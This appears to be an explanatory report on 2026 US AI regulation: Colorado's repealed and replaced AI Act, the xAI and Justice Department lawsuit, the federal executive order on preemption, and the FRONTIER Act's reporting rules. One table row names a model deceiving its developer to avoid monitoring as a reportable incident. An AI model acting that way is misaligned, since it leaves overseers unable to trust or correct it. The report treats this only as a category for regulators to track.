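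On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the Colorado case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). President Trump had criticized the Act by name in an executive order the previous December. The department relied only on equal protection, arguing that a company liable for unequal results would have to adjust its outputs by race or sex, which would itself be discrimination. It also objected to an exemption for systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

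The argument about unequal results is too broad, because it would apply to any law that holds employers responsible for unintended effects, whether or not they use AI. A company can also often fix a biased tool by dropping an irrelevant criterion, without treating any applicant differently because of race or sex. The exemption was easier to challenge because it expressly allowed some systems that take protected traits into account.

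A magistrate judge paused enforcement on April 27 at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser, without ruling on any of these arguments. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. The order protects every company, not just xAI, and also covers any replacement law that Colorado enacted in the same session.

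### What the replacement kept and dropped

Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change partly to industry pressure and partly to xAI's lawsuit. The lawsuit may have led legislators to act faster, but the task force had proposed much the same approach three weeks before xAI sued.

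The new law covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes tools such as calculators, spell-checkers and software that only summarizes information for a human.

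| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's risk program, impact assessment and yearly review | Required | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Public statements about high-risk systems | Required | Dropped |
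| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Required, but not for impact assessments |
| Notice that a tool is in use | Required | Required, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Required after an adverse decision |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

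Under the new law, the Denver retailer could put a notice on its job application page. If its software helped reject an applicant, the retailer would have 30 days to explain in plain language its decision and the software's role in it. The applicant could then ask for details such as the tool's name and the sources of its data. They could correct a wrong employment date but not the software's score.

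The right to human review is stricter about the reviewer, who must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, look at the relevant evidence, and not simply defer to the software. It is looser about when the retailer must offer a review, requiring one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could leave out many applicants if thousands apply for each job.

Both laws treat a violation as a deceptive trade practice, so penalties come from Colorado's general consumer protection act. The new law gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. He can sue without waiting if the violation is knowing or repeated, or if he thinks it can't be fixed. The grace period ends in 2030. For the first budget year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job, which is very little for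 a law that covers hiring, lending, housing and schools across the state.

The law's sponsors see it as a workable compromise. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who also sponsored the 2024 Act, called the earlier version "pretty aggressive" and perhaps ahead of its time in CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Senate President James Coleman said the bill reflected "years of work" and was reasonable for businesses to follow in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The bill passed with large bipartisan majorities, which no earlier attempt to amend the Act had achieved.

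EPIC emphasizes that the state gave up the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also objects that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant, and most health care providers and health insurers are exempt from the main duties except when they make employment decisions.

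EPIC is right about the main loss. Coleman, whose full name is James Rashad Coleman, told CBS News that he once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied again as James and got it. If software had made the first decision, the new law would let him learn of its role and ask a person to review the decision, but it would not require anyone to test whether the software favors applicants named James over those named Rashad.

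The sponsors can fairly reply that the old safeguards never protected anyone and that the new law strengthens some existing rights. A person who sues under Colorado's discrimination laws can hold the developer liable as well as the deployer, with fault divided between them. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. These rules could give software companies a reason to test their tools voluntarily, but they help applicants only once they have enough evidence to sue.

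### Few states followed Colorado

Colorado's 2024 Act drew on a Connecticut bill that failed the same year, reportedly after Connecticut's governor threatened a veto. Morrison Foerster (2026) found that most state AI laws still target a particular industry or use, such as employment, health care or chatbots. Even after the repeal, Colorado was unusual in applying one set of rules to developers and deployers across many kinds of decisions.

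The closest equivalent is a set of California privacy regulations that also start on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California covers only tools that make a decision without meaningful human involvement, while Colorado also covers tools that guide or assist a person. If the retailer's recruiters understood the scores, weighed them against other information and had the authority to decide differently, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's still could. Colorado also has no minimum company size, whereas California generally exempts businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds. But California requires businesses, with some exceptions, to offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a human.

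### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The new law requires Weiser to adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. His department proposed a first set on August 11, revised it on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

The draft rules would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched. A recruiter who saw a low score and rejected the applicant would trigger the presumption, though the employer could rebut it with evidence that the recruiter had independently reviewed other substantial information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter and a tool can reach the same answer separately. That is true, but usually only the employer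 knows how its recruiter decided, so it makes sense for the employer to provide the evidence.

Crenshaw also objected to rules that would make deployers name each source of personal data and show people their scores on request. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Weiser's department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations," and Crenshaw noted that this promise is not binding. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but argued that many of them would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

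The lawsuit could delay enforcement anyway. The April order gives xAI 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to request an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine counted them from the new law's enactment, which gave a deadline of June 11. The order's wording is awkward, but counting from the rules fits better with the joint motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce even a replacement law until the rulemaking was over.

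xAI may have less to challenge now. The new law contains neither the duty of care nor the diversity exemption that the Justice Department attacked, and EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot. xAI could still argue that the required notices and explanations are compelled speech.

If Weiser adopts the rules at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file, and the court will then need time to rule. Companies will have to comply from January 1, but unless the court changes its order, the attorney general will never be able to penalize violations before the ruling or in the 14 days after it.

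## Federal attempts to override state AI laws since the vote

Federal attempts to override state AI laws continued after the Senate voted to take the moratorium out of one bill. In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They dropped the plan in early December. On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

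### What the order can do

An executive order is an instruction to federal officials and cannot displace a state law. Only a federal statute, a valid regulation issued under one, or the Constitution itself can do that. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, pointed out that the order does not claim to preempt any state law. It is meant to make preemption easier later and to make state AI laws more costly to keep in the meantime.

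The order required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and deny some BEAD money to states that have them, and other agencies had to look for grants they could withhold from the same states. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national transparency standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain which state laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. White House advisers had to draft legislation for Congress.

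The advisers could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. But these exceptions cover only the draft legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law and agencies could withhold grants because of one. Some conservative commentators thought either step was unrealistic, but Bullock was less sure, because states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety laws.

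A draft of the order that leaked in November attacked both California's SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act, but the final version left SB 53 out. Bullock took this as a sign that a federal challenge to SB 53 had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

### The lawsuits

The order suggests two grounds for suing states. The first is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against state AI laws in September 2025. The firm relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The Court said a law's burden on interstate commerce must not be "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

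Bullock thought this argument would probably fail against the best-known state AI laws. He read *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about California's pork rules, as generally allowing state laws that do not deliberately favor local businesses. SB 53 is hard to attack on that ground because many of the companies it regulates are Californian. Even under *Pike*, a judge would have to disagree with New York's legislature and find that the RAISE Act does little for safety before striking it down.

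The second ground is that federal regulations already preempt some state laws. But there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with, and Bullock noted that a company with a good preemption case could bring it without the government's help.

In Colorado, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit and relied on equal protection rather than either of those arguments. Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the year's federal moves from November 29, names no other state that the department has sued over AI. xAI also brought the challenge in California, where it sued over AB 2013.

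### The broadband money

The order threatened far more BEAD money than the $500 million at stake in the version of the moratorium that the Senate struck. In June 2025 the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD made states choose their internet providers again under rules that lowered costs. It also withdrew approval for spending on things other than network construction, such as digital literacy classes. Together these changes freed an estimated $21 billion, an average of about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the program.

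In *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (2026), Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, set out the legal theory that the order seems to rely on. The BEAD statute lets the agency approve a state's spending plan only if the plan is "in the public interest" and serves the statute's purposes. AI applications increase demand for fast internet, so one could argue that a state that burdens AI undermines the networks that BEAD pays for.

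McGrail thought the states had the better argument. The public-interest test in the BEAD statute applies to a state's proposed spending, with no reference to the state's other laws. Congress also set each state's share by formula, and money that a state fails to use must go to other states under the same formula. If the agency could cut off a state over its AI policy, it could override the formula at will. By the same logic, it could punish states for regulating cryptocurrency, which also needs the internet. The Supreme Court has required Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims powers of great economic and political importance, and to state the conditions on federal grants unambiguously, but the BEAD statute never mentions AI.

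States might struggle to get a court to hear these challenges. The statute exempts BEAD decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies. It sends disputes to one federal court in Washington, which must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not protect an agency acting outside its powers, but McGrail noted that the Supreme Court had recently described that exception as narrow.

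For these reasons the threat could work even if it is unlawful. Bullock considered the grant conditions the part of the order most likely to influence state legislation. California and New York can afford to lose the money, and their politicians have reason to fight Trump. A smaller Republican-led state might prefer to drop an AI bill. West Virginia's share would be about $570 million, or 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. That is probably too little for a court to call the condition unconstitutional coercion, but it is still a large sum for the state to risk over a chatbot law.

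Broadband Breakfast reported the threat in November 2026 but did not identify any state that had lost money. It is harder to know whether any legislators quietly abandoned bills because of the threat.

### The White House framework and the FTC's proposal

The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in the legislative framework it published on March 20, 2026. The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

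On July 1, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption applies when Congress has not expressly overridden a state law, but a company cannot obey both state and federal law or the state law obstructs the federal one. The order's theory was that a state law against unequal results could push a developer to alter accurate outputs, which would deceive its customers in violation of federal law.

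EPIC replied in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, and judges are free to reject it. The theory also fits ordinary cases poorly, since an employer that stops using a biased hiring tool, for example, has not deceived anyone.

By July, Colorado had repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The FTC statement was still a proposal in late November. If the FTC adopts it, companies might use it against Illinois's HB 3773, which forbids discriminatory use of AI in employment.

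### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

Only Congress could do what the moratorium would have done, and in June 2026 it received a more serious proposal. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On June 4 they published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It was 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

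Unlike the moratorium, the June draft contained national rules on safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblowers, many of them modeled on SB 53. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

The sponsors and their critics disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) said that the draft would turn the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards. It said the draft would also override AB 2013 and part of SB 942, California's law on marking AI-made content, but would preserve rules on how companies deploy and use AI and general laws on civil rights, privacy and product liability.

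Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to read the phrase more broadly. He pointed to a case about California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and California argued that it was regulating only sales. The Supreme Court disagreed because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule about training models by presenting it as a rule about selling them. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Colorado's new law, and might override chatbot laws that companies can satisfy only by changing how they train their models.

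The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the draft far narrower than the moratorium but identified the same difficulty, because many state laws do not separate development from deployment. Groups representing industry, labor and civil society all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The sponsors responded with a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. Its savings clauses exempt generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and states' own purchase and use of AI. AB 2013 would probably survive this version because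 that law concerns training data, not catastrophic risk.

The word "new" could mean that California may keep SB 53 but not add to it. However, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace them. The summary mentions no end date for the preemption, which would have lasted three years under the June draft.

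Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the changes but still objected to the preemption clause. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. But whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas closed to the states, so SB 53's protections would probably remain.

### What would happen to SB 53's reports

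The two bills would affect SB 53's reporting duties differently.

| | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body | A new under secretary of commerce |
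| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Reportable if it materially raises catastrophic risk | Not reportable | Reportable if it materially raises catastrophic risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

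If someone stole the weights of a frontier model from a San Francisco company and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft. The June draft would require it to tell the federal government within 15 days, and the FRONTIER Act within 72 hours. California's attorney general could ask to receive the reports and could sue companies that failed to file them. On incident reporting, the FRONTIER Act would therefore protect Californians more than SB 53 does.

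The state would lose protection elsewhere. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a safety framework if they have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, while SB 53 sets only a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $600 million in revenue that had spent $800 million on AI would have to publish a framework under California law but not under the federal bill. A young company with little revenue and huge training costs would be in the opposite position.

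The under secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting system, and developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. If preemption began on the day the bill became law, California would lose its reports months before the federal ones started. After that, California's legislature could not tighten the rules even if they proved too weak.

Trahan proposed a way around this last problem on November 19 in a summary of an updated bill. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text later. The summary calls for floor preemption, meaning that federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force.

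If the FRONTIER Act's rules were a floor, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but the state could set a 48-hour deadline instead. The company with $600 million in revenue would still have to publish its framework. But someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. SB 53 has the slower deadline but the better whistleblower protection, so it is not obvious which law is more protective overall. Companies would also still have to follow any stricter state law, so a floor would not give them the single national standard that the sponsors promised in July.

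### After the November 2026 elections

According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Republicans will then no longer be able to pass a moratorium through budget reconciliation with only Republican votes, as they tried to do in 2025.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

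Democrats will find it hard to pass floor preemption too. They would need Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and then Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks this favors modest rules. He argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but a bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The executive order does not depend on Congress, so the task force and the grant conditions can continue whichever party has the majority.

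### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws raise costs for every company that operates nationally. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told the House Judiciary Committee that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in protecting interstate commerce, and that "parochial AI mandates" should not reach beyond a state's borders. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), the bill's sponsors said that one standard would give developers clear rules, spare small firms from red tape and help the United States stay ahead of its adversaries.

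The sponsors' announcement gives no estimate of what the patchwork of state laws costs, and indirect evidence suggests that complying with the frontier laws costs little. A company can use the same documents in California and New York, and Bullock noted that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework, which cannot have cost much. Few small firms train models large enough to fall under these laws.

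The argument about small firms is stronger against AB 2013 and Colorado's new law, which apply to companies of any size. But the FRONTIER Act would override the frontier laws, which differ least from state to state, and leave AB 2013 and most rules for deployers in place.

Laws that mostly require disclosure also seem unlikely to make the United States lose its lead over China, and the sponsors offered no evidence that SB 53 had delayed a model. A future state law that required approval before each release could cause real delays, so the argument is stronger against laws that states might pass next.

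Bullock, who opposed the June draft's preemption, made a stronger case for federal rules. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of auditors who were too lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws provides.

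But Congress could create all of this without stopping states from going further. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and Bullock worried that broad preemption would leave the country with rules written for 2026 models long after those models were out of date.
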